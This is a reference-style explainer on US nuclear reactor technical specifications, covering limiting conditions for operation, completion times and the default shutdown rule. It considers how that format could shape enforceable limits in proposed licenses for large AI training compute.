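# Reactor technical specifications as a template for limits in compute licenses

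## What reactor technical specifications are and what a compute license would limit

Technical specifications are the part of a US nuclear reactor's operating license that sets binding limits on how the plant may run. They cover the conditions that must hold while the reactor operates, the tests that verify those conditions, and what the operator must do when they are not met. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, can enforce them like any other term of the license. A compute license, meaning a government permission to operate a large AI computing facility or to carry out large training runs on it, is still mostly hypothetical. Researchers have been proposing licenses for advanced AI since at least 2023, and some cite nuclear power as a precedent. It is an open question whether such a license could set limits as exact and enforceable as a reactor's.

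### The rule behind the specifications

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) requires anyone who applies for a license to operate a reactor to propose technical specifications in the application. The NRC then puts them into the license, along with any others it finds appropriate. The specifications must come from the plant's safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the plant and calculates how it would behave in a range of accidents.

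Technical specifications require a reactor's operator to keep the plant within the assumptions used in its safety calculations. The emergency-cooling criteria, restated in the NRC's July 2026 proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, limit the calculated temperature of the fuel cladding (the metal tube around the fuel) to 2,200 °F after a break in a large coolant pipe. To calculate that temperature, the applicant's engineers assume, for example, that the reactor was running at or below a certain power and that a certain number of emergency pumps started. If the operator later runs the plant above that power, or with fewer working pumps, the calculation no longer describes the plant.

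The applicant must also submit a summary of the reasons for all the specifications except the administrative controls. Engineers call these reasons the bases. They go into the application but do not become part of the specifications. In the NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors, for instance, the limits fill one volume and the bases another. The limit therefore binds as written. Outside an emergency, an operator who believes the reason for a limit does not apply on a given day must still comply with it or ask the NRC to amend the license.

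The specifications fall into several categories. Safety limits are bounds on process variables, such as coolant system pressure, that protect the physical barriers guarding against a release of radioactivity. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, find the cause, and wait for the Commission's authorization before restarting it. Limiting safety system settings are the points at which automatic protective devices act. If a variable has a safety limit, the device must be set to act early enough to correct the problem before the reactor reaches that limit.

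Limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) state the minimum equipment capability or performance with which the facility may operate. An operator who fails to meet an LCO must either shut the reactor down or follow a remedial action permitted by the specifications. The remedial option matters in practice because it lets a plant keep running for a time with something broken, on terms that the operator and the regulator agreed on in advance.

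Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show equipment still works and the plant is within its limits. Design features are fixed properties of the plant, such as materials and geometric arrangements, that no other category covers and that would significantly affect safety if altered. Administrative controls cover the management, procedures, records, audits and reports of the organization that runs the plant.

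Section 50.36 also applies to fuel reprocessing plants, which chemically recover usable material from spent fuel, but requires a narrower response from them. When an LCO for one process step is not met, the operator must shut down that part of the operation or take a permitted remedial action, while the rest of the plant may keep running. A computing facility is similar, since its operator can stop one job or one group of machines without stopping the others.

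### From 1968 to 2026

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published the rule in December 1968. Under one odd provision, if a license does not designate any technical specifications, the entire safety analysis report counts as the specifications. Every detail in the report would then bind the operator, including details with no bearing on safety. Writing technical specifications is therefore largely a matter of selecting which details should be binding.

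For a long time there was no common test for what belonged in a reactor's technical specifications. They grew to include minor requirements alongside vital ones, all of them binding. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a policy statement with four criteria for deciding which items need a limiting condition for operation (LCO), and in July 1995 it added the criteria to section 50.36 of its regulations. Holders of licenses issued before August 18, 1995 could keep their existing specifications.

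By July 9, 2026 the NRC had amended section 50.36 nine times since 1968, most recently on December 30, 2024. On July 1, 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a proposal to rewrite much of the surrounding regulation, which it called its most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. The proposal responds to a May 2025 presidential order that called for a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations. It has 17 main provisions, and none of those that Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarizes concerns technical specifications. The NRC's list of amendments to Part 50 does not include section 50.36.

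The proposal could still change what future specifications contain. It would revise section 50.34, which governs the safety analysis report, and define a "design basis event" using a numerical threshold for how often the initiating event occurs. Because applicants derive specifications from the safety analysis, analyzing different accidents can lead to different limits even if the wording of section 50.36 does not change. Public comment closed on August 31. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, was aiming for the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Power Magazine also reported that the agency asked for comment on technical specifications, among other topics, in a separate proposal on nuclear materials and fuel facilities.

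### Accelerators, FLOP, training and inference

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips that perform many arithmetic operations at once. Operators connect thousands of these chips into a cluster to work on a single job, and house the clusters in data centers. The work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications. FLOP is the total amount of work, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the rate at which a chip or cluster does it.

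A compute license has to distinguish a facility's rate of computation from the total computation used to train a model, which are easy to confuse. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on a real job, runs at 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In about 58 days, or 5 million seconds, it performs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the same figure for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A cluster half the size could reach that total in twice the time, so limiting a facility's size does not by itself limit how much computation goes into one model.

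Training produces a model. The developer's software feeds data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it performs well. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The same accelerators can often do both, and they can also do scientific computing unrelated to AI. An inspector who counts a facility's accelerators therefore learns what the facility could do, but very little about how the operator is using it.

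Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks nuclear models of governance suit frontier training mainly because of its size. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and he thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of H100-class accelerators (the H100 was Nvidia's leading chip when he wrote) and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. These projections date from 2024 and assume that the trends of the preceding decade continue. If they do, the training runs to be licensed would be large, expensive and hard to hide, like reactors.

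### Proposals for a license

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early case for licensing frontier AI, meaning highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The white paper has 24 authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies. It treats licensing as the strictest of several ways to secure compliance with safety standards, after voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that can impose penalties. The advantage of licensing over penalties is that a developer has to satisfy the government before acting.

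The license that Anderljung and colleagues describe could apply at either of two stages. A deployment license would let a developer release a model widely as long as the developer kept meeting the standards, much as a drug company may sell only drugs that have passed proper testing. A development license would let the developer build the model, and might require security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for licensing development. Someone may steal or leak a model before its release, companies use models internally and in small trials long before release, and some models may never be meant for release. They point to precedents in the special certificates and operating restrictions for experimental aircraft, and in the US program under which people who possess certain dangerous pathogens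 must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

Belfield's scheme starts from the computation instead. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators already prepare. Eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs beforehand, as regulators now do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized usage reports so that nobody could conduct a large run unnoticed. Unlike the white paper, Belfield would also bar companies that refuse oversight from accumulating the chips that a frontier run needs.

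These proposals would license different things. A license to release a model covers a product, and a license for a training run covers a project that ends after some months. A reactor license covers a facility and the organization that operates it continuously for decades. Anderljung and colleagues leave open whether the government should license the activity or the company. Anyone who wants to borrow the reactor format must make that choice early, because a rule that equipment must be working requires a facility and an operator responsible for it.

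### The case against licensing

Anderljung and colleagues set out most of the standard objections to their own proposal. One is that a license raises the cost of entry. Small companies may be unable to handle paperwork that large ones can, so regulation can increase the power of incumbents. It can also burden research on AI safety and reliability, which would worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies and support for smaller organizations. Belfield answers that a compute threshold spares small developers altogether because only a few companies can afford a frontier run, and that these companies do one or two runs a year and would find compliance a small fraction of what they already spend.

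Belfield's answer holds only while dangerous capabilities require enormous runs. He concedes that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms or new methods of distributed training removed that requirement. If smaller runs could produce equally capable models, the regulator would have to lower the threshold and require licenses from smaller firms, or leave those runs unlicensed.

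A second worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture is more likely when the industry knows far more than the agency, as is usually the case in AI. Anderljung and colleagues recommend heavy investment in government expertise, independent advice, and waiting periods before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated. Their paper's own author list includes staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which shows how hard it is to separate regulation from the industry. The paper notes, however, that authorship does not imply endorsement by an employer.

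The strongest objection to a reactor-style license is that the risk is poorly understood. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that methods for testing models for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage, and that their own definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for regulatory use. They warned that regulating too early could lock in rules based on a poor understanding. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of that year. That judgment doesn't settle whether later models should be licensed, but the problem of method remains. Reactor specifications are derived from a safety analysis, and where nobody can yet produce one of comparable quality, regulators have much less basis for setting a numerical limit.

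Some clauses are still possible despite this. A regulator can check whether a monitoring system is running, or how many operations a job has used, without first determining how dangerous the resulting model is. But the reason for such a clause may be weak even if the clause is enforceable.

### What the nuclear comparison has produced so far

Scholars have drawn on nuclear history for some time, but seldom on the operating license. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI. Most of the review covers the early atomic age, deterrence and arms races, and international bodies modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The fourth category, domestic safety regulation, is relatively new.

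The works in that category treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible templates. Several call for a single external oversight body with a clear mandate. Others recommend that developers set acceptable risk thresholds beforehand and demonstrate that their activities stay below them, a principle called affirmative safety. Other proposals include nuclear-style liability rules and deciding in advance which events a developer must report. Hatz finds this group "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

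This optimism should be discounted somewhat. Hatz records the same differences between nuclear technology and AI throughout the literature: software is intangible, AI changes quickly, private companies dominate it, monitoring is hard, and there is no agreement about the risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. She argues that a comparison can still be useful, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That argument supports the comparison as a way of thinking, but a license clause has to work when an inspector applies it, and the differences matter fully there. Her account of the domestic works covers oversight bodies and risk management but not technical specifications.

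Nobody appears to have published a draft compute license written as technical specifications, with limits, remedial actions, deadlines and tests. Anderljung and colleagues describe in general terms what a license might require, and Belfield describes stages of oversight. A drafter using the categories of section 50.36 might start with counterparts like these.

| Category in 10 CFR 50.36 | In a reactor license | Possible counterpart in a compute license |
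|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A bound on a variable that protects a physical barrier | A ceiling on the total FLOP that may go into one model |
| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which an automatic device acts | A lower total at which the cluster's software halts the job |
| Limiting condition for operation | The lowest equipment capability for operation | Network isolation and activity monitoring in working order |
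| Surveillance requirement | Tests, calibrations and inspections | A scheduled test of the shutdown control |
| Design features | Materials and geometric arrangements | The type of accelerator and the links between clusters |
| Administrative controls | Management, procedures, records and reports | Job records, responsible staff and incident reports |

A list of permitted workloads, which might allow inference but not the training of new models, would belong with the LCOs. The 1995 criteria require an LCO for an operating restriction that certain accident analyses take as a starting assumption. A restriction to inference would play much the same role if the operator had analyzed the facility only for that use.

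The FLOP ceiling fits its row least well. Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a pipe fails and set the limit below it. Governments use training compute as a proxy for a danger that nobody has measured yet because, as Belfield explains, they often learn what a system can do only after the developer has trained it. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that researchers might discover laws that predict dangerous capabilities from a model's data, algorithm and compute. Without such laws, a drafter can define the ceiling exactly but may still have trouble explaining why it shouldn't be ten times higher.

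## How to read and apply a limiting condition for operation

LCOs take up most of a reactor's technical specifications, and would probably take up most of a compute license in the same form. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, its model for one family of pressurized-water reactors, is a good text to learn from. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* page lists the fifth revision, from September 2021, as current. The model is not binding on its own. A utility adapts it for its own license and fills in the values left in square brackets.

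The format was developed in response to problems with imprecise wording. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, the first reactors each had custom specifications, which plant staff and NRC inspectors interpreted in very different ways. The agency began developing standard versions in the 1970s and issued improved ones in the 1990s. The improved versions use a three-column table that lists the condition, the required action and the completion time.

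### The LCO statement and its applicability

Specification 3.1.4, on control rods, is short enough to go through in full. Control rods absorb neutrons. Operators withdraw them from the core to let the chain reaction run and insert them to stop it, moving them in groups, one small step at a time. The LCO has two parts joined by AND. Every rod must be operable, meaning that the rod and its support systems can do their jobs. Each rod's indicated position must also be within 12 steps of the position the step counter gives for its group.

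The second part defines the limit by the readings of the position indicator and the step counter, so an operator doesn't have to know where the rod really is. If the two differ by 13 steps, the plant does not meet the LCO, whatever the operator believes about the rod's position.

The applicability statement comes next, which here is "MODES 1 and 2". A mode is a defined operating state of the plant. The NRC model has six, and they apply only while the reactor vessel contains fuel.

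| Mode | Title | Reactivity (k-eff) | Share of rated thermal power | Average coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | 0.99 or more | Above 5% | No limit |
| 2 | Startup | 0.99 or more | 5% or less | No limit |
| 3 | Hot standby | Below 0.99 | No limit | [350] °F or more |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Below 0.99 | No limit | Between [200] and [350] °F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Below 0.99 | No limit | [200] °F or less |
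| 6 | Refueling | No limit | No limit | No limit |

K-eff is the ratio of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction to neutrons in the generation before. When it is 1, the reaction just sustains itself. The power figures leave out decay heat, which the fuel keeps giving off after the reaction stops. Mode 6 has no entries because it is defined by the bolts on the vessel's lid. All of them are fully tight in Modes 4 and 5, and at least one is not in Mode 6. The mode numbers rise as a plant shuts down, from Mode 1 toward Mode 5.

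LCO 3.0.1, the first of a set of general rules that govern all other LCOs, requires the operator to meet each LCO in the modes listed in its applicability statement. The rod limit therefore stops applying once the reactor is in Mode 3. Many required actions end in a shutdown because a crew that can't fix the problem can take the plant to a state where the requirement no longer applies.

Some limits still apply after the reactor shuts down, so the crew can't use shutdown to avoid meeting them. LCO 3.1.1, for example, applies in Modes 3, 4 and 5 and in the part of Mode 2 before the reaction sustains itself. It covers the shutdown margin, which is how far below a self-sustaining reaction the reactor would be if every rod except the strongest were inserted. If the margin is too small, the crew must start adding boron, another neutron absorber, to the coolant within 15 minutes. In a computing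 facility, a requirement to protect model weights from theft would resemble this limit, since a thief can copy a stored model while the accelerators are idle.

A compute license would need its own modes, with boundaries as easy to check as a temperature or a loose bolt. One such boundary could be the number of accelerators working on one job. A mode called "research use" would be unsuitable because the operator and the inspector would have to argue over whether the facility was in it.

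### Conditions, required actions and completion times

The actions table covers the ways in which the plant may fail to meet the LCO. For the control rods it comes to this:

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. One or more rods inoperable | A.1.1 Verify the shutdown margin, OR A.1.2 start adding boron to restore it | 1 hour |
| | AND A.2 Be in Mode 3 | 6 hours |
| B. One rod out of alignment | B.1.1 Verify the shutdown margin, OR B.1.2 start adding boron to restore it | 1 hour |
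| | AND B.2 Reduce power to 75% of rated power or less | 2 hours |
| | AND B.3 Verify the shutdown margin | Once per 12 hours |
| | AND B.4 Check the peaks in the core's power distribution | 72 hours |
| | AND B.5 Re-evaluate the safety analyses and confirm that they still hold | 5 days |
| C. The crew has not done what Condition B requires in time | C.1 Be in Mode 3 | 6 hours |
| D. More than one rod out of alignment | D.1.1 Verify the shutdown margin, OR D.1.2 start adding boron to restore it | 1 hour |
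| | AND D.2 Be in Mode 3 | 6 hours |

Suppose a crew finds at 10:00 on a Monday that one rod is 15 steps from its group. Condition B applies. By 11:00 the crew must have verified the shutdown margin or begun adding boron. By noon the reactor must be at 75% power or below. The crew must also verify the margin again every 12 hours, finish the power distribution checks by 10:00 on Thursday, and confirm by 10:00 on Saturday that the safety analyses hold for a reactor with one rod out of place. If it misses any of these deadlines, Condition C gives it six hours to reach Mode 3.

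Condition B sets no deadline for putting the rod back. The plant may keep running at reduced power as long as the analysis supports it. This action is tied directly to the safety analysis, because the engineers have to redo the calculation when the plant departs from what they assumed.

AND and OR are the only logical connectors in the specifications, and the numbering shows which items each one connects. B.1.1 and B.1.2 share the prefix B.1, so the OR between them applies only within that step. The NRC's harder example allows A.1, or A.2, or A.3, where A.2 consists of A.2.1 together with either A.2.2.1 or A.2.2.2. In logical notation that is A.1 ∨ (A.2.1 ∧ (A.2.2.1 ∨ A.2.2.2)) ∨ A.3, so the crew has four ways to comply. When ordinary legal prose uses "and" and "or" in one sentence, it is often unclear how many options there are.

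Completion times for a condition all start when the crew enters it. In another of the NRC's examples, a crew must be in Mode 3 within 6 hours and in Mode 5 within 36. The 36 hours include the time taken to reach Mode 3, so a crew that reaches Mode 3 after three hours has 33 left to reach Mode 5. Where the completion time is "immediately", the crew must act without delay and in a controlled manner.

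LCOs can cover inaccurate predictions as well as broken or misplaced equipment. LCO 3.1.2 requires measured core reactivity to stay within 1% Δk/k of the predicted value. A larger gap means that the engineers' model of the core is wrong somewhere. The licensee then has seven days to re-evaluate the core design and safety analysis, decide whether the core is fit for continued operation, and set suitable restrictions. A similar clause for AI training could compare the FLOP a job has used with the developer's forecast and require a review when the two differ by more than a stated percentage.

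### When the clock starts

Unless the text says otherwise, a completion time begins when a senior licensed operator on the shift crew who is responsible for plant operations determines that the plant does not meet an LCO, even if the equipment failed earlier. If a pump breaks on Sunday and the operator determines on Wednesday that it is inoperable, the repair time runs from Wednesday. Scheduled tests limit how long a failure can go unnoticed. The model's suggested interval for checking rod alignment is 12 hours.

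The first of 12 changes in TSTF-529, a package the NRC staff went through with the industry, clarified the starting point, "time of discovery." The NRC approved the package's fourth revision in April 2016, according to *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* (Mann, 2021), an industry proposal on a different rule.

If the clock starts with a person's decision, that person can delay the deadline by delaying the decision. The NRC partly addresses this at reactors by licensing senior operators individually, so a particular person has a license at stake. Data centers have no equivalent licensed position. A compute license that copied the rule without creating one would leave the start of every deadline to an employee of the company whose training run was about to stop.

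Drafters must also decide whether similar items share a deadline. In one NRC example, a single 4-hour completion time covers any number of inoperable valves. If a second valve fails before the crew repairs the first, the crew can extend the deadline by at most another four hours. In a second example, a note above the table allows "separate condition entry" for each valve, so each gets its own four hours. Valves could then fail one after another for a week without anyone missing a deadline. In a license for a facility with thousands of accelerators and perhaps hundreds of identical monitoring devices, that one-line note could make an otherwise strict clause ineffective.

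Under LCO 3.0.2, when the crew discovers that the plant doesn't meet an LCO, it must carry out the required actions for the conditions that apply. If the crew restores compliance before the completion time runs out, or the plant leaves the modes in which the LCO applies, the crew doesn't have to finish those actions unless the text requires otherwise.

### The default shutdown and the rule on changing modes

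No drafter can foresee every combination of failures, so the specifications include a default, LCO 3.0.3. It applies when the plant does not meet an LCO and either the crew hasn't met the associated actions, the table has no action for the situation, or the action listed in the table is to enter LCO 3.0.3. Several tables list that action for severe losses, such as three or more required sources of alternating current being out of service.

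Under LCO 3.0.3, the crew must begin shutting down the plant within 1 hour and reach Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 within 13 and Mode 5 within 37. All four deadlines are counted from when the crew enters LCO 3.0.3, and reaching one mode early does not move up the deadline for the next. In an example from *LCO Applicability*, part of the bases for the U.S. EPR reactor design, a crew that reaches Mode 3 in 2 hours has 11 more hours to reach Mode 4, because the total allowed is still 13.

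The first hour was added later. The 1975 text required pressurized-water reactors to be in hot standby within one hour, according to slides by the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group that proposes changes to the standard specifications. In 1980 the NRC changed this to one hour to begin and six more to reach hot standby. The first hour lets the crew prepare an orderly shutdown and warn the dispatcher who balances the electrical grid.

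The industry would like more time. Mann's draft, written for the same task force, would allow 24 hours before a shutdown begins if the entry was unplanned and the operator assesses and manages the risk. He argues that going quickly from full power to cold shutdown is itself a risk, while most of the equipment in question is on standby and its failure doesn't disturb a running plant. He counts 52 immediate shutdowns required by the specifications in about 1,000 reactor-years between 2010 and 2020, or one per reactor about every 19 years. Only about half of the shutdowns that crews began under LCO 3.0.3 in that period ended with the plant actually shut down, and Mann infers that a little more time would often avoid one. A plant that stays on line also keeps earning money. But the rarity of these shutdowns is also a reason to keep the strict rule, because a rule that seldom applies costs the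 industry little.

The proposal had changed by late 2024 but was still undecided. Honcharik (2024), in *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF*, reports that the NRC staff wanted a fuller justification for lengthening the initial delay from 1 hour to 6 hours. The staff also asked the industry to consider a threshold for "instantaneous risk", so that the worst failures would still lead to a shutdown. Nobody at the meeting disputed the need for a default rule.

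A compute license needs such a default at least as much as a reactor license does. Engineers have decades of experience with how pumps and valves fail, but much less with how the safeguards around a large training run fail. If a license listed only the failures its drafters had thought of, an operator facing a different one could claim that no duty applied.

LCO 3.0.4 covers moves in the other direction, toward power. When the plant does not meet an LCO, the crew may not enter a mode in which that LCO applies unless one of three conditions holds: the LCO's actions permit operation in that mode for an unlimited time; the operator has assessed the risk of the inoperable equipment, found the move acceptable and put any suitable precautions in place; or the particular specification contains its own allowance. LCO 3.0.4 does not prevent mode changes that are part of a shutdown.

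The rule on starting up with defective equipment used to be stricter. In *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications* (1987), a letter to all operators of light-water reactors, the NRC concluded that the stricter rule was delaying startups unnecessarily. If the required actions made it safe to run indefinitely with a given defect, it made little sense to forbid starting up with the same defect. The equivalent question for a data center is whether a developer may begin a new training run while one of its monitors is out for repair. A repair deadline doesn't answer that question, so the license needs a separate rule.

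### Two pumps, worked through with dates

The NRC's Example 1.3-2 combines most of these rules. Its Condition A covers one inoperable pump and gives the crew seven days to restore it. If the crew misses that deadline, Condition B requires Mode 3 within 6 hours and Mode 5 within 36 hours. The table has no condition for two inoperable pumps.

The gap is deliberate. NRC (1980) told reactor licensees that it wrote the standard specifications to preserve the single-failure criterion, under which a safety system must still work if any one component fails. If a system has two pumps and either can do the job, being without a spare is tolerable for a short time, but the system can't perform its function if both pumps are lost.

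Suppose the crew declares the first pump inoperable at 08:00 on June 1, which is day 0.

| Time | Event | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 08:00 (day 0) | First pump inoperable | Condition A; restore by June 8, 08:00 |
| June 4, 08:00 (day 3) | Second pump inoperable | LCO 3.0.3; begin shutdown by 09:00, Mode 3 by 15:00, Mode 4 by 21:00, Mode 5 by June 5, 21:00 |
| June 4, 13:00 | First pump restored | Leave LCO 3.0.3; Condition A continues for the second pump |
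| June 9, 08:00 (day 8) | Last moment to restore the second pump | Otherwise Condition B; Mode 3 by 14:00, Mode 5 by June 10, 20:00 |

On June 4, after the crew has started to reduce power, the mechanics get the first pump working. The second pump is still out, but Condition A covers having one pump out, so the crew can stop the shutdown. (If the reactor had already reached Mode 3, the crew would have to satisfy LCO 3.0.4 before starting it up again.) The crew now needs to work out how long it has to repair the second pump.

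The crew never left Condition A. The seven-day clock for that condition started on June 1 and kept running through the hours under LCO 3.0.3, and restoring a pump does not reset it. Without further relief, the deadline would be June 8 (day 7), only four days after the second pump failed on June 4, rather than June 11 (day 10).

The specifications give some relief when a second item fails while the first is still out, and remains out after the first is back. The deadline is then the earlier of two times:

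- the original completion time, counted from entry into the condition, plus 24 hours
- the original completion time, counted from discovery of the second failure

Here the first gives 7 + 1 = day 8 and the second gives 3 + 7 = day 10. The earlier is day 8, so the second pump must be back by 08:00 on June 9.

If the allowed time is *T* days, the first failure is on day 0 and the second is on day *s*, the deadline is day *T* + 1 or day *s* + *T*, whichever is earlier. The extension is therefore never more than a day. If the second pump had failed 12 hours after the first, the extension would have been 12 hours. If the mechanics had fixed the second pump first, there would have been no extension, and the first pump's repair would still have been due on day 7.

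The cap prevents a plant from running for long periods without its spare. If each failure started a new seven-day period, two unreliable pumps that broke in turn could keep a plant in Condition A for months. A drafter who writes only "restore within seven days" hasn't specified whether a second failure restarts the clock.

### Alternating between conditions

The extension rule applies within one condition, so a plant could still prolong operation with equipment out of service by moving among several conditions, as the NRC notes in Example 1.3-3. The LCO in that example requires two functions, X and Y, each with its own trains, or redundant sets of equipment. Condition A allows seven days with one X train out, Condition B allows 72 hours with one Y train out, and Condition C allows 72 hours to restore either train when one of each is out.

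An operator could use these as follows. An X train fails on day 0. On day 6, a day before the deadline, a Y train fails. The crew restores the X train half a day later and so leaves Conditions A and C, with until day 9 to fix Y. On day 8 the X train fails again, which starts a new seven-day period, and the crew then repairs Y. Only an X train is now out of service, as on day 0, but the deadline is day 15. The crew has met every completion time and could repeat the cycle, even though the plant has not met the LCO at any point since day 0.

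The specifications used to prevent this by giving certain required actions a second completion time, measured from the first failure to meet the LCO and equal to the sum of the two individual times, or 10 days in this example. The NRC's *Status of TSTF 439* (2006) explains why the agency agreed to remove these caps. They hardly ever made a difference, because the necessary run of simultaneous failures is so unlikely, and they made it harder to introduce completion times based on calculated risk. The NRC also considered that other rules, requiring plants to assess and manage the risk of having equipment out of service, gave enough protection.

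Under the current text, alternation of this kind is inconsistent with the basis of the completion times. The operator must have administrative controls that limit the total time the LCO can go continuously unmet, but the text gives no figure. According to the 2006 letter, no specific technical specification now limits the total. Some licenses kept the numerical limits for much longer. Duke Energy's *Supplement to the Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-439* (2021) shows that it was still seeking to drop them at four of its plants.

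A compute license should keep the fixed limit on total time out of compliance. The NRC's case for removing it rests on the low odds of two pieces of equipment failing at just the wrong times. Those odds give little reassurance in a data center, where an operator might be able to take a monitor out of service with a software command and a company behind schedule on a training run has a motive to do so. The limit would also be easier to enforce than a duty to have controls, since an inspector could check it from the records.

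### A dispute over one verb

Even with this much care, some cases remain unclear. Under many required actions, the crew must "verify" something within a set time. The NRC's discussion paper *Verification of item within a specified Completion Time* (2020) was prompted by an instructor at the agency's training center, who asked whether a crew that checks at once and finds that the thing is false must move to the next, stricter condition immediately or may wait until the time runs out.

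In one of the instructor's cases, a battery cell has low electrolyte, and the crew has 12 hours to verify that the cell isn't leaking. Suppose the crew finds a leak within minutes. If it must act on the leak immediately, it has 2 hours to restore the battery and then 12 hours to reach Mode 3. If it may first use the full 12 hours allowed for verification, it has a much better chance of replacing the cell and avoiding a shutdown.

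The NRC staff interpreted the action to mean that remaining in the condition is safe only if the fact to be verified is true, so the plant must move to a safer condition once that fact proves false. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a failed verification would give the plant extra time. But the instructor also found a passage in the bases, on the current flowing into a battery, that seemed to give the operator the whole period to bring the value within its limit. The staff asked the industry how plants were applying such actions. The question arose about 25 years after the improved specifications came into use, among people who worked with them daily. A compute license could avoid the problem by stating in one sentence what follows when a verification fails.

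### Five tests of precision

The five tests below check whether a clause is precise enough to enforce, though a clause can pass all of them and still set the wrong number. They are this reference's own, drawn from the format of the LCO. The NRC offers no short test of this kind.

1. The clause limits a defined quantity. Rod alignment is the difference between two named readings, and thermal power is the total rate at which heat passes from the core to the coolant. "Training compute" is not yet a defined quantity in this sense, because it leaves open which operations count.
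2. It gives a number, and the instrument's error is small enough for the number to mean something. If the true total can be 20% above what a facility's counter shows, a reading of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP leaves open whether the job has already passed a limit of 10²⁶.
3. A particular person can decide, at a given moment and with the information at hand, whether the facility meets it. At a reactor this is the senior licensed operator on shift.
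4. Failure leads to a stated action with a clock, and the clause makes clear when the clock starts and what happens if it runs out.
5. Someone other than the operator can check. Plant staff carry out the scheduled tests themselves, so the test is whether an inspector with the same text and the same records would reach the same answer.

"The licensee shall not train models that pose an unreasonable risk" fails the first three, and no shift supervisor could apply it in the middle of the night.

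The NRC also uses this format outside reactors. *Completion Times*, a section of its certificate for a spent-fuel storage cask, explains deadlines in almost the same words as reactor specifications do. In a computing facility, logging servers could record the jobs that run on each accelerator. A first attempt at a condition might require two of these servers to be operable whenever a single job uses more than 1,000 accelerators. All the numbers here are placeholders and are not based on any safety analysis.

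| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. One logging server inoperable | A.1 Restore it to operable status | 7 days |
| B. The operator has not completed A.1 in time, OR both servers are inoperable | B.1 Stop every job that uses more than 1,000 accelerators | 6 hours |

This draft does fairly well on the last four tests. A count of accelerators has little measurement error, a shift supervisor can see whether a server is working, the actions have deadlines, and an inspector can read the logs. The draft fails the first test because it doesn't define "job". A developer could avoid the clause by splitting one training run into two jobs of 900 accelerators each and letting them exchange results over the network.

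## Choosing what to limit and where to set the number

A precise clause can still limit the wrong thing or set a number that nobody can defend. Reactor engineers use the accident analysis to decide what to limit and where to set the number. A drafter can use the same method for a compute license only if someone has done a comparable analysis for AI.

### The four criteria

Section 50.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an LCO for every item that meets at least one of four criteria:

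1. Instruments that detect a significant weakening of the coolant pressure boundary (the vessel, pipes and other parts that hold the coolant) and show it in the control room. In NuScale Power's small reactor design, for example, two of three methods of detecting coolant leaks must be operable.
2. Process variables, design features and operating restrictions that are starting assumptions in the analysis of certain design-basis accidents. These are accidents that the designer must show the plant can withstand, and the criterion covers those that break or strain a barrier holding back radioactive material. Shutdown margin is an example, since all of NuScale's safety analyses start from a minimum margin.
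3. Equipment on the "primary success path", meaning the equipment that analysts count on to bring such an accident under control. The valves that relieve excess coolant pressure are an example.
4. Equipment whose importance to public safety has become clear from experience in running plants or from a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would cause an accident. A typical example is the remote shutdown system, which lets a crew shut down the reactor from outside the control room.

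NuScale compared its design with these criteria and explained why it left out some LCOs found in the standard specifications. For each LCO under criterion 2 or 3, the NRC staff's review names the main accident analysis that relies on the item the LCO covers, so a reader can trace the limit back to a calculation.

The criteria keep the list fairly short. Leak detection is the only LCO that meets criterion 1, both at NuScale and in the standard specifications. NuScale's application puts some other limits in a manual that each plant's owner keeps and controls. Compute requirements could be divided the same way, with the analysis used to decide which ones go into the license.

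An AI regulator could probably use criterion 4 first. Criteria 2 and 3 require an accident analysis, but a record of incidents may show that a safeguard matters before anyone can calculate how much.

### Where 2,735 psig comes from

Operators of a pressurized-water reactor keep the coolant under high pressure so that it doesn't boil. Engineers give the pressure in psig, or pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. These are the main levels at a typical Westinghouse plant:

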